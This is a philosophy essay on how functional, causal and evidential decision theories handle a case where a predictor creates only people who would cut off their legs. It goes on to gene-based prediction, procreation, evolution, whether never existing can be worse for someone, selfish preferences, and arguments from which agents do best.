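Without coin tosses, the causal reasoner now has no stable policy. If she expects everyone to cut, she prefers to keep, which she still values at 2 because she imagines changing her own act while the other agent's stays the same. If she expects everyone to keep, she prefers to cut, so her preference keeps reversing, as the driver's does. When she can randomise independently, she always has at least one stable policy, and *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this guarantee to games with several players. Cooper and colleagues show that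 their results require the independence assumption, and concede that their version of CDT works badly where randomising is impossible.

They also note that a causal reasoner who may be simulated influences either the prediction or her physical act, but not both, while an FDT agent treats her choice as settling both. With the main numbers, this difference has no practical effect, because 6 is more than 5 whether or not the agent can toss a coin. It matters only when life without legs is worth less than half as much as life with them.

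### If the simulation cares only for itself

The assumption of a shared goal matters even with the main numbers. The theorems use a single utility function for every run, so in this model the simulated agent must value the created agent's life exactly as the created agent does. If the simulated agent cares only about herself, as Bentham's Bulldog assumes, and cutting hurts, the only stable policy is to keep, and the predictor creates nobody.

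Always cutting can be stable even if the simulated agent doesn't care fully about the created agent. Suppose, ignoring the pain, that the simulated agent values the created agent's life at a fraction w of its value to the created agent. If everyone always cuts, an agent who doesn't know whether she is simulated or created values cutting at (6w + 6)/2 and keeping at 10/2, so always cutting is stable only if w is at least 2/3. At w = 1/2, the stable policy is to cut with probability 5/6, which gives the created agent an expected value of 5.56 instead of 6.

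## How the predictor knows: simulation, genes, parents and evolution

A creator can predict, without simulating anyone, who would cut off their own legs. He might test embryos for a gene, or look up what their parents did. A CDT or EDT agent who knows that she exists, and is sure that she isn't a simulation, keeps her legs whichever method he used. An FDT agent needs to know the method, because she cuts off her legs only if some earlier process computed what her decision procedure returns and the result affected whether she came to exist. A predictor who runs her procedure meets both conditions.

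### Reading a gene

Suppose the creator tests possible embryos for a gene instead of simulating anyone, and creates only those that carry it. Half of all possible embryos are carriers. Of the carriers, 99% would grow up to cut off their legs, and so would 1% of the rest. His record is then as good as the simulating predictor's, since he creates 990 of every 1,000 possible people who would cut off their legs and 10 of every 1,000 who would keep them.

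An FDT agent asks what would be different if her procedure returned "keep". Her genes would be the same, and so would the result of the test. Judged from before the test, she has an even chance of existing whatever her procedure returns:

| How the creator decides | FDT value of cutting | FDT value of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| He runs her procedure | 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 |
| He tests for the gene | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

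So she cuts off her legs for the first creator and keeps them for the second, although nobody could tell the two apart by their records.

The gene test has the structure of the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. If 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, an EDT agent values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000, so she abstains. CDT and FDT agents treat their chance of having the lesion as the same whether or not they smoke, so they smoke and gain $1,000. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the problem as a diagram with one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. It also allows smoking to cause some cancer,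 which most versions rule out. With "cutting" in place of smoking and "existing" in place of cancer, the diagram describes the gene-testing creator.

To show that the lesion differs from a predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding promises. She accepts a promise to take only one box, offered before the predictor makes his prediction, because it causes him to fill the box. She refuses a promise never to smoke, because it does nothing about her lesion. The created person can't promise anything in time, but we can run a similar test by editing her blueprint so that she would keep her legs. A simulating predictor would reject the edited blueprint, but the gene tester would still accept it as long as the edit left the gene alone.

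The 99% figure can't hold for FDT agents, though. If FDT recommends that carriers keep their legs, every carrier who follows it will keep them, and the creator will be wrong about all of them. His accuracy must come from people who decide differently, perhaps by giving in to an urge the gene produces. For the gene to be an equally good predictor of FDT agents' choices, it would have to influence their reasoning.

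It may also matter how the creator learned what the gene means. Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, discusses Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene", in which Omega doesn't simulate anyone and fills the boxes based on a gene that correlates with people's choices. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that Omega may have discovered the correlation by studying people, some of whom followed UDT. If the UDT followers all took one box, their genes would correlate with one-boxing, so the study would amount to an indirect simulation of UDT. A creator who surveyed earlier people might likewise have come across FDT agents. But if only ten of the thousand carriers in his survey reasoned as the created person does, the correlation he found would be nearly the same whatever those ten did.

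MacAskill thinks most predictors would work from clues of this kind. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know how you behaved before. It might have painted the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle not to pick it up. None of these predictors runs your algorithm, so FDT recommends taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result. MacAskill answered that the case for one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

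That is a fair complaint about how FDT handles Newcomb's problem. In the creation case, though, the same feature makes the theory easier to accept, because FDT asks people to give up their legs only if the creator worked through their reasoning when choosing whom to create.

One can also distinguish between methods of prediction without accepting FDT. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors, possible with today's technology, who do better than chance by exploiting statistical patterns. EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than 50% of the time, but Neal argues that one should take both against such a predictor. He thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, in which case CDT also recommends one box, because the participant might be the simulation. His argument is causal,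 so it supports taking one box only when the agent might be the simulation, whereas FDT also supports it when the predictor calculates the agent's decision on paper.

### From a regularity to a predictor

If the method matters this much, there should be some point at which a gene test turns into a prediction. MacAskill argues that any such point would be arbitrary. He imagines a physical process, S, that resembles the lesion and tends both to make people take one box and to put money in the opaque box. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Next he adds an agent who sees from S that someone will take one box and puts the money in the opaque box for that reason. Because this agent is making predictions, he expects supporters of FDT to recommend taking one box. He asks why it should matter that the influence of S passes through an agent, and what happens if the agent only partly understands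 what she is doing.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. At some point in the series, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny change in S's physical makeup could make that difference.

Heighn denies that adding the second agent changes FDT's recommendation, which is to take two boxes either way. Heighn argues that subjunctive dependence is what matters and that an agent who only reads S relies on a correlation, so the case is still the smoking lesion problem. omnizoid answered that the second agent looks at the person's brain and acts on what it is likely to output, so her forecast does depend on the person's algorithm. omnizoid considers it "flatly irrelevant" whether she runs the algorithm or relies on something else that predicts its result,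 because the payoffs and the odds are the same.

A commenter on omnizoid's post pointed out that this changes the example. MacAskill's agent looks at S, not the brain, and S is upstream of the person's decision theory. The commenter added that if S did depend on her decision procedure, FDT would recommend one box whether or not an agent stood between S and the money. This seems right, and it answers the first half of MacAskill's objection. omnizoid makes a different complaint, that a theory shouldn't distinguish between methods with equal odds. An FDT agent would say the odds are equal only for someone who treats her choice as evidence.

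The series of gradually changing cases is harder to dismiss. Suppose that the creator runs the agent's procedure with probability *f* and otherwise relies on the gene. The agent then exists with probability (1 + *f*)/2 if the procedure returns "cut" and (1 − *f*)/2 if it returns "keep". With the main numbers, FDT's advice switches to cutting when *f* passes 1/4. But both options are worth 3.75 at that point, so an agent who slightly misjudges *f* there loses almost nothing. Every theory that compares expected values switches in this way, as EDT does in the ordinary Newcomb problem when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

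This defence works when the creator uses one method or the other. It is less clear how she should treat a single process that only partly resembles her reasoning. She could let *f* be her confidence that the process computes her procedure. But MacAskill also holds that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a process runs, and if he is right, there is no fact for her to be confident about. The objection about sudden switches therefore seems to depend on the objection about indeterminacy.

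### A father who faced the same choice

Unlike genes, parents deliberate, and a parent may have reasoned exactly as his child does. Schwarz uses this in the Procreation case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You are deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make your life miserable, though you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that you wouldn't exist. It would therefore be better if FDT recommended having them, so an FDT agent has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and is much better off.

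In this story, the earlier run of the procedure was your father's own decision, not a prediction or simulation. Let a childless life be worth 10, a miserable one 6 and never existing 0, and let *r* be the probability that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Assume that otherwise you would exist whatever you chose. Having a child then has an expected value of 6 and staying childless has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*), so an FDT agent has a child if *r* is above 0.4.

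In the creation case, the disposition that is best for the agent is also the one FDT recommends, but in Procreation the two differ. Someone who could design the created person, and wanted the best for her, would make her a cutter, because the predictor examines her disposition before creating her. The same designer would make you childless, because your father never examined your disposition and only happened to share it. As Schwarz points out, FDT looks beyond the consequences of the agent's own dispositions, since it has her suppose that FDT in general gave a different recommendation. Heighn's view that deciding well is the same as being the right type of agent therefore doesn't support having the child, because the best type of person to be is a childless one whose father followed FDT.

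Heighn objects instead that the case is unfair. It specifies that the father followed FDT, so FDT agents do worse because they follow FDT, not because of anything they decide. A reader of Schwarz's post made much the same point in 2022, saying that a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. omnizoid replied that FDT agents could do better by following CDT, and Heighn answered that the question was whether to have a child, not which theory to follow. In Heighn's corrected version, Procreation*, your father follows whatever theory you follow. FDT agents then exist because their fathers, like them, chose to have children, while CDT agents never exist because their would-be fathers chose not to.

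Heighn is right that we can't compare how well two theories do by giving their followers different fathers. But we can still ask, without comparing the theories, what you should do in Schwarz's case if your father follows FDT and you have yet to choose. Even in Procreation*, your father has already chosen by the time you ask this.

Other critics have asked why the father had a child at all, if it made him miserable. Presumably his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the family. A commenter on Schwarz's post, artifax, traced this line to a first ancestor who did not owe his existence to such a choice and so had no reason to have a child. He would have stayed childless, so none of his descendants would exist, and no FDT agent could face the problem. Another commenter, James, objected that your existence depends on what FDT recommends but your father's existence did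 not, so his decision must have differed from yours in some way, and FDT could have recommended different things to the two of you.

Schwarz told artifax that he had never meant the case to be deterministic. He told James that he had said only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, not that your father did. CDT and EDT can handle such a case, and he was willing to be corrected about FDT if someone applied it properly.

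His answer seems sufficient, because what an FDT agent does depends on what she believes. The family line can begin with a man, perhaps conceived by accident, who had a child because he wrongly believed that his father had faced the same choice. His descendants hold the same belief, and in their case it is true. This account fails only if the first ancestor could tell that he was the first, since his decision procedure would then have had a different input.

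### Owing children to evolution

The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* had already extended this kind of reasoning to everyone's ancestors in 2011. It replaces Prometheus with evolution by natural selection, under the name Azathoth, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A one-boxer thinks that the box contains a million dollars because she isn't going to take the other one.
2. In the same sense, a knife has a handle because a handle will be useful, and you exist because you are going to have lots of children.
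3. So if you take one box to get the million, you should also have as many descendants as you can, to have existed.

The author saw that this might call for cheating, rape or murder, and provisionally advised weighing a lower chance of having existed against everything else one values.

Saying that evolution has no mind is not enough to avoid the problem. The author asks what you would do if Omega told you that a physical law determines whether the money is in the box. An FDT agent takes both boxes if the law puts money in the box whenever a certain gene is present, but only one if what the law does depends on the result of her reasoning.

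Evolution looks much more like the first kind of law. One commenter pointed out that it produces descendants of those who reproduced, without foreseeing whether you will reproduce or containing any computation similar to you. The author responded with a modified predictor, who finds the past player most like you and fills the box only if that player took one box. An FDT agent would want to know whether the past player reasoned as she does or merely resembles her.

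So if her decision had any counterpart in the past, it was her ancestors' decisions about children. Several commenters replied that those ancestors had never come across this argument. One compared the situation to inventing a product and finding that no shop sells it, because nobody had thought of it before. The same commenter described a planet where the argument probably would work. Conditions there stay almost the same for an unimaginable number of generations, and nobody can leave messages for the future, so each generation starts where the previous one did.

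The post anticipates this reply and suggests describing the reasoning more abstractly, since people have always been able to think themselves out of having children. The large number of ancestors strengthens this answer. Suppose each ancestor had an independent 1% chance of deciding by your procedure, and would have had no children if it had returned "no". For 51 ancestors, the chance that none decided that way is just under 0.6, which by the main numbers is enough for an FDT agent to make the sacrifice. To resist the argument, one has to say that the chance for each ancestor is far below 1%. It probably is, since hardly anyone has decided to have children in order to have existed. The choice is also rarely between having children and having none, and ancestors whose procedure returned "two" when it could have returned "ten" would still have had descendants.

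Another commenter calculated that your parents certainly had a child, because you exist, even if you are 95% likely to choose as they did. This reply treats your existence as settled, so omnizoid can use it but a defender of FDT cannot.

One reply that FDT agents *can* use treats the argument as a smoking lesion problem. Acting well against one's evolved drives corresponds to smoking, and having genes that encourage this corresponds to having the lesion. Someone objected that genes influence the final decision to reproduce and not just the urge, which makes the case more like Newcomb's problem. The answer was that your decision affects whether you pass on your genes, but not whether you inherited them. Another commenter thought that genes can make people promiscuous but can't settle whether they use contraception, so people could indulge the desire and still have no children. This didn't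 resolve what an alien should do if its genes controlled its choices more closely.

The author came to see parents' expectations as a more serious case than evolution. Plenty of people must have had parents who were justifiably confident about how they would turn out, and who wouldn't have had them otherwise. Some of those expectations will have been repugnant. The author also noticed that the argument would give an AI system a reason to want whatever its creators intended.

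But parents usually form expectations of a child without working out how that child will reason. Before conception they don't know which child they will have, so they expect the same of any child, and their expectation doesn't depend on what this child's decision procedure returns. With the main numbers, an FDT agent should give up her legs to meet their expectations only if a child who would disappoint them was less than 60% as likely to be born as one who wouldn't. That could happen if they chose among embryos, as Prometheus did, and could foresee how each would reason.

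### A creator who fixes the choice

A creator who can decide what the people he makes will do doesn't need to predict their choices. In Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega says that it created you after tossing a coin. On heads, it put a million dollars in the opaque box and made you someone who would take only that box in this problem. On tails, it left the opaque box empty and made you someone who would take both boxes. You don't know how Omega ensured your choice. It may have given you EDT or CDT, or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

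An EDT agent takes one box, because doing so shows that the coin landed heads, and Treutlein agrees with this choice. He expects agents who follow theories like FDT to take both, because a coin isn't a decision procedure and doesn't depend on one. In a second version, Omega creates you in the same way but then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the result. Treutlein thinks a UDT agent would probably take one box here. He finds this change odd, since the correlation between choices and money is the same in both versions. omnizoid made the same complaint about the lesion, but Treutlein draws the opposite conclusion, that one should take one box in both versions.

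A commenter questioned whether EDT deserves the credit. Suppose Omega makes six children, three on heads and three on tails, and gives one of each to a teacher of CDT, a teacher of EDT and a teacher of a theory like FDT. The heads children all take one box and get the million, whatever their teachers told them. The EDT teacher's tails child intends to take one box but somehow takes both. Treutlein answered that Omega could instead have made the tails children unable to find EDT convincing. He also doesn't see the children's lack of real choice as an objection, because physics determines everyone's choices. But an ordinary person whose choices are determined may still decide differently after hearing a good argument, and Omega has made sure that these children won't.

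Another commenter thought the choice does make a difference, because if the coin lands tails, Omega would never install a procedure that returns "one box". Returning "one box" therefore ensures that the procedure isn't in the tails world. Treutlein found this plausible, but he suspected a UDT agent who reasoned this way would have to give up smoking too.

What an FDT agent would do depends on how Omega made the agent, which the story leaves open. If Omega searched for a procedure that returns "one box", it had to work out what each candidate returns. Whether you have this procedure then depends on its output, so FDT recommends one box. If Omega instead added a fixed rule to whatever brain was at hand, it never computed your procedure, and FDT recommends both boxes, though the rule may stop you from taking them. The lesion is like the fixed rule, because it isn't selected for what anyone's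 reasoning returns.

The same detail matters for omnizoid's first wording of the creation case, which had a creator but no predictor. If the creator gives everyone he makes a strong urge to cut off their legs, he would have made the same people whatever their procedures returned, so an FDT agent who can resist the urge should keep her legs. If he instead searches for people whose procedures return "cut", he is doing what Prometheus did, and she should cut off her legs.

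## What an agent loses by never existing

In the policy calculation, keeping one's legs is worth only 0.10, because 99 times in 100 the agent never exists, and that outcome counts as 0. The creation case assumes that existing without legs is better than never existing. CDT and EDT agents who know that they exist don't use this assumption, but FDT and UDT agents need it. Philosophers dispute whether never existing can be worse for a person than existing.

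### Dying and never having lived

Someone who dies at thirty loses the years they would have lived, but it is hard to say who loses anything when the predictor rejects 990 possible keepers, since those keepers never exist.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that starting a person's life is more like saving it than it seems. His opponent says that we benefit someone only if we make him better off than he would otherwise have been at that time, and that nobody is badly off through never existing. Parfit considers a man whose life we saved. If the man is better off than he would be dead, then people can be worse off for being dead, and it is unclear why they can't also be worse off for never existing. If he isn't, then by the opponent's requirement saving his life didn't benefit him. Few people will accept that, so they must relax the requirement for saving lives,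 and Parfit sees no reason not to relax it for starting them too.

Parfit's claim is only about people who do exist, so we know who might never have existed. This answers an opponent who might reply that we can refer to a dead man, whereas there are no particular people who never exist.

Parfit did concede that if a man had never existed, this would not have been worse for him, so perhaps causing him to exist can be *good* for him but not *better* for him. How good it is depends on how much his life is worth living. McMahan (2013) draws the same distinction, and Parfit (2017) later called such goods "existential benefits".

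This concession is a problem for the creation case because a policy calculation requires comparing each life with never existing. The created person can still say that a life without legs is good for her and that a life with them would be better, but she can't say that either life is better for her than never existing.

### Can it be better for her that she exists?

The philosopher John Broome argued that never existing can't be worse for an agent. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, he wrote, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for."

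Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The value of existence*, reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. The states are abstract, so we can compare them even if only one is actual. The person must exist, and she does, so never existing is worse for her than her life. If she had never existed, there would have been no one for this to be true of, and they agree that nothing would then have been worse for her. Broome moves from "is worse for her" to "would have been worse for her", a step we rarely notice because in most comparisons the person exists either way.

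Another philosopher, Krister Bykvist, holds that an outcome can be better for someone only if she has a higher level of well-being in it, and a person who never exists has no level to compare. Melinda Roberts assigns such people a level of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this nonsensical, since a person has to exist to have any level of well-being. They hold instead that an outcome can be better for someone without her being better off in it. They suggest asking what a person's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life for her over no life, and no life over a miserable one, and these preferences don't require assigning a level of well-being to someone who never exists.

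The guardian angel makes the affirmative answer easier to understand, but I doubt it would persuade Broome. Someone who thinks that never existing cannot be worse for a woman will also deny that an angel could prefer her existence for her sake. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that their account becomes circular if "for her sake" just means "because it is better for her".

The negative answer has its own problem, because it applies equally to bad lives. If never existing can't be worse for someone than a happy life, it can't be better for her than a life of torment either. In *It's Good To Create Happy People*, Bentham's Bulldog uses this parallel to argue against the view that creating a happy person is neutral because it leaves nobody better off. By the same reasoning, creating a miserable person would be no worse than neutral.

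If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, the creation case's assumption is true of everyone the predictor creates, but being rejected is not worse for the people he rejects. omnizoid could use this, since almost all of the disadvantage of being a keeper would then arise in cases where nobody exists to suffer it. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz and argues that in one important sense not coming into existence can harm a person.

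### Ranking worlds one is not in

A defender of cutting can avoid most of this dispute, because expected utility theory requires only that the agent rank outcomes, not that they be good or bad *for* her. As Broome himself pointed out, a person can prefer one history of the world to another even if she doesn't exist in both.

Suppose a woman's mother died giving birth to her. She enjoys her life but still wishes that she had never been born and her mother had lived. Whatever we say about her welfare, she clearly prefers a world without her to the actual one.

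So the 0 in the creation case marks where the agent ranks a world without her, which need not be a level of well-being. Only its distance from the other numbers matters, since adding 100 to all three would change no choice. If the value of that world is N, the policy formula makes cutting worth 5.94 + 0.01N and keeping worth 0.10 + 0.99N. Cutting is better whenever N is below about 5.96, so an agent who chooses by policy should cut even if she ranks never existing only slightly below a life without legs.

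But the ranking doesn't determine whether she should choose by policy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks creating happy people is good but rejects FDT's advice.

### Three agents

People differ in what they want concerning their own existence, and the policy calculation comes out differently for each of them.

An agent who *wants to exist* prefers a world where she exists and has a life worth living to a world without her. The main numbers are for an agent with this preference, and given those numbers, she chooses to cut.

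A *conditional egoist* cares how her life goes if she has one, and has no view about whether she has one. She compares policies only across the cases in which she exists. In those cases she gets 6 if her policy is to cut and 10 if it is to keep, so she keeps her legs however accurate the predictor is. No fixed value of N would reproduce her attitude. With an N of 6 she would keep her legs here, but if the two lives were worth 100 and 60, she would cut with the same N. Strangely, she would refuse even if the predictor asked only for a pinprick, although almost nobody with her disposition would ever exist.

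An *impartial* agent cares how many people there are and how well they live, and doesn't mind whether she is one of them. Her answer depends on what the predictor does after he rejects someone. If he leaves the place empty, the sum is the same as for the agent who wants to exist. If he gives it to another candidate, the replacement will usually be a cutter, and in the population described earlier the average created person has a life worth 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 10 = 6.04. Assume that the replacement's reasoning doesn't depend on hers:

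| Agent | Value of cutting | Value of keeping | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to exist | 5.94 | 0.10 | Cut |
| Conditional egoist | 6 | 10 | Keep |
| Impartial, place left empty | 5.94 | 0.10 | Cut |
| Impartial, place given to someone else | 6.00 | 6.08 | Keep |

If all the candidates reason as she does and the predictor continues looking until he fills the place, keeping is easily the better choice, because he will eventually fill it by mistake with someone whose life is worth 10.

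The impartial agent in the table adds up the value of lives. An agent who cared about the average instead would keep her legs if other people's lives averaged 8, because another life at 6 would lower the average. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object to such views because adding a good life would then make the world worse without being worse for anyone.

If these agents condition on their existence, the differences disappear and all of them keep their legs.

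Wanting to exist can also commit an agent to more than losing her legs. In a LessWrong puzzle from 2012, Omega gives you a machine that would create Bob the Jerk, who would make your life worse. Had Bob existed instead of you, he would have created you if and only if he expected you to create him. Suppose a coin toss decided which of you came first, and your life is worth 6 with Bob around and 10 without him. Creating him is worth 6, because you then exist however the coin lands. Refusing is worth 5, because you then exist only if you came first. So if you choose by policy and want to exist, you should create him. One objection was that the trade is unfair because Bob, who is defined partly by his attitude to you, is less likely to have existed than you are. With these numbers, you should refuse if his chance of coming first was below 40%.

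### Preferences about "me, here"

Most people are selfish in a way that is just as hard to fit into UDT as the conditional egoist's preferences, which may seem contrived. A UDT agent gives a utility to each whole outcome, described from the outside. The description can include everybody who exists and everything that happens to them, but not which of them is *me*. Philosophers call preferences "indexical" if they depend on which person is me.

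Wei Dai raised the problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* and gave a simple example in the comments. A selfish person is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, she hopes that it will choose the two units, since she has no reason to favour either copy. Once the copy exists, if it is selfish in the same way, it takes the one unit for itself. She can foresee this, so she would rather change her own values before she is copied. Values that an agent would want to replace in this way are not *reflectively consistent*.

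Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on what it perceives. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works like this.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and its designers write a detailed description of the agent itself into it from the start.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

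The agent that values its perceptions and the one that narrows its concern both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to rewrite themselves. The agent with a built-in description avoids this problem, but humans are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

In the creation case, an agent like AIXI discards every possibility that conflicts with what it has perceived, so it keeps its legs. The agent that narrows its concern cares only about subjects who, like it, have observed that they exist. If it still uses its prior probabilities and adds up the welfare of those subjects, a world where the predictor creates nobody counts as 0, and it gets 5.94 for cutting and 0.10 for keeping. So it cuts off its legs, although it won't pay the mugger. Becoming selfish is therefore not enough to give someone a reason to keep her legs, because she also has to stop counting the worlds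 where she doesn't exist.

One commenter thought that humans don't need a built-in description, because a goal can point to whoever holds it, just as a stored file position refers to different data on different computers. This seems a plausible account of how people can be selfish. But in a world where the predictor never created the agent, the goal has no holder to point to, and a UDT agent must still assign that world a value.

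Dai also asked what a selfish person should do on discovering that her values are unstable. She could *freeze* them by replacing "me" with a fixed description of the person she now is. A conditional egoist would then have to decide how much a world without that person is worth, which her old values did not specify. Or she could decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and *rewind* them. Dai notes that if she goes back to before her first observation, she becomes impartial instead of selfish, and whether she cuts depends on whether someone else would have taken her place. Dai left open which of these is right, and whether people should instead keep the decision theory they have, even if it looks irrational.

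He still listed it as an open problem in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He put "solves" in quotation marks because UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that agents have no indexical values. In 2024, a commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considered a compromise in which agents with indexical values are correct to update on their own existence. The commenter found it odd that correct reasoning would be so rare, since most agents that can rewrite themselves will have given it up, but thought this might be acceptable.

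Omnizoid and Heighn accept the same ranking of outcomes and still disagree, so their disagreement can't be only about what they want. The demand for reflective consistency also has little force for the created person, because nobody could have changed that person's values before the predictor acted. The selfish person in Dai's example, by contrast, has time to change her values before the copying.

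### Waking the sleepers

In the sleeper variant that Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026, everybody already exists. The predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes only those he expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and waking up is very good for the sleeper.

Suppose staying asleep is worth 0, and a waking life is still worth 10 with the leg and 6 without it. As a policy, cutting off the leg is worth 0.999 × 6 = 5.994, and keeping it is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. These numbers are almost the same as in the creation case, but we no longer need a philosophical argument for the 0, because a sleeper who never wakes loses decades of her life, much as if she had died.

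The three agents also no longer differ. If they choose by policy, all three cut. The conditional egoist can't set aside the cases in which she stays asleep, because she exists in those cases too and her life goes badly. The impartial agent has no replacement to consider.

Nearly all of the dispute remains, but neither side has to say anything about people who never exist. Critics of FDT still say that the sleeper is already awake when she decides, and an FDT agent still answers that the simulation ran her decision procedure before she woke. The simulation would have to run the procedure she will use thirty years later, which may not be the one she had when she fell asleep.

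The delay makes cutting look more pointless, since the waking is so far in the past, but it also means she loses less by cutting, because she has already had thirty good years with both legs. If a life in which she cuts is therefore worth 9 instead of 6, cutting is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time.

The variant also gives defenders of FDT an argument they could not use for the created person. If a selfish sleeper had been warned before she fell asleep, she would have wanted to bind herself to cutting, just as Dai's selfish person wants to change her values before the copying. The sleeper can reply that nobody warned her and that she never bound herself, but unlike the created person, she already existed and could have been warned.

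## Which agents do better, and whether that shows who is rational

Defenders of FDT often point to its results. omnizoid summed up Heighn's view as saying that agents who follow FDT get more utility on average than agents who follow CDT or EDT. Heighn accepted this summary for the creation case. Whether the claim is true depends on which agents we average over.

### Existing people and possible people

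Take the earlier example of 1,000 possible people who would cut off their legs and 1,000 who would keep them. With the main numbers, this is how they fare:

| | Cutters | Keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People he creates | 990 | 10 |
| Value of each life | 6 | 10 |
| Total value | 5,940 | 100 |
| Average per possible person | 5.94 | 0.10 |

Keepers do better than cutters per existing person (10 to 6), but cutters do better per possible person. Both sides can accept every figure in the table.

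In the ordinary Newcomb problem these two averages are the same, because everyone whose choice the predictor examines goes on to play. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The two averages differ when players can see the money before they choose. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) quotes a passage in which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagine such an experiment with a million subjects. Ten thousand of them found a million dollars in the first box, and only a hundred of those also took the extra thousand. Those hundred did better than anyone else, but the people who found the million and left the thousand outnumbered them 99 to 1, just as cutters outnumber keepers.

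Neither average is independent evidence for the theory it favours, because choosing which people to divide by already settles whether to condition on existence, which is the point in dispute. Dividing by existing people conditions on existence and gives omnizoid's 10 and 6, while dividing by possible people does not and gives FDT's 5.94 and 0.10.

A defender of cutting might say that averaging over existing people is like counting only the survivors of a drug trial. A drug that killed 99% of patients and slightly helped the rest would look beneficial. But the patients who died had existed, and they lost something by dying. Whether the 990 rejected keepers are like them depends on what, if anything, someone loses by never existing, and choosing whom to include in the average can't settle that.

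Sometimes it is obvious which count is right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner, John, whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red, and then he forgets the round. Under EDT, he should pay, because red is weaker evidence of tails if he might have rigged the light.

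On average, a group of 1,000 prisoners who never pay will see a red light 1,000 times in total, and on 900 of those occasions (90%) the prisoner will be tortured. A group of 1,000 who always pay will see a red light 1,090 times, and on 945 of those occasions (about 87%) the prisoner will be tortured. So the payers do better per red light. But half of each group is tortured, so paying only loses them money. We should count prisoners here rather than sightings, since it is people who are tortured. In the creation case, there is no equally obvious reason to choose between counting existing people and counting possible people.

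A tournament among agents of every kind in a simulated world full of predictors would not avoid the choice, because the organizers would have to decide how often each problem comes up. If they included the creation case, they would also have to decide whether an agent the predictor never creates scores 0 or is left out of the scoring.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper gave the argument from success its usual form, a question that one-boxers put to two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that irrational people will get rich if someone who is good at predicting behaviour rewards predicted irrationality. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a two-boxer called Rachel admits to her friend Irene, who refuses the thousand, that she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel envies Irene's options but does not approve of Irene's choice, and she says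 she was right to take the thousand because it was the most she was ever going to get.

In the creation case, a cutter has nobody to ask why they aren't rich. The 990 keepers who did worse than she did don't exist, and the ten who exist are better off than she is, so they could ask her instead. She couldn't give Rachel's answer, because 10 was available to her when she chose. She would have to say that if she had been like them, she would almost certainly never have existed.

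The question can also be put to one-boxers. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

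So EDT agents do better in some problems and worse in others. One could conclude that success is irrelevant to rationality, or that we need a theory whose followers succeed in more problems.

### Testing decision theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes the second view. Greene thinks that if we remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who tend to do best are the most rational. It would be odd for an agent's rationality to be one more obstacle to getting what she wants.

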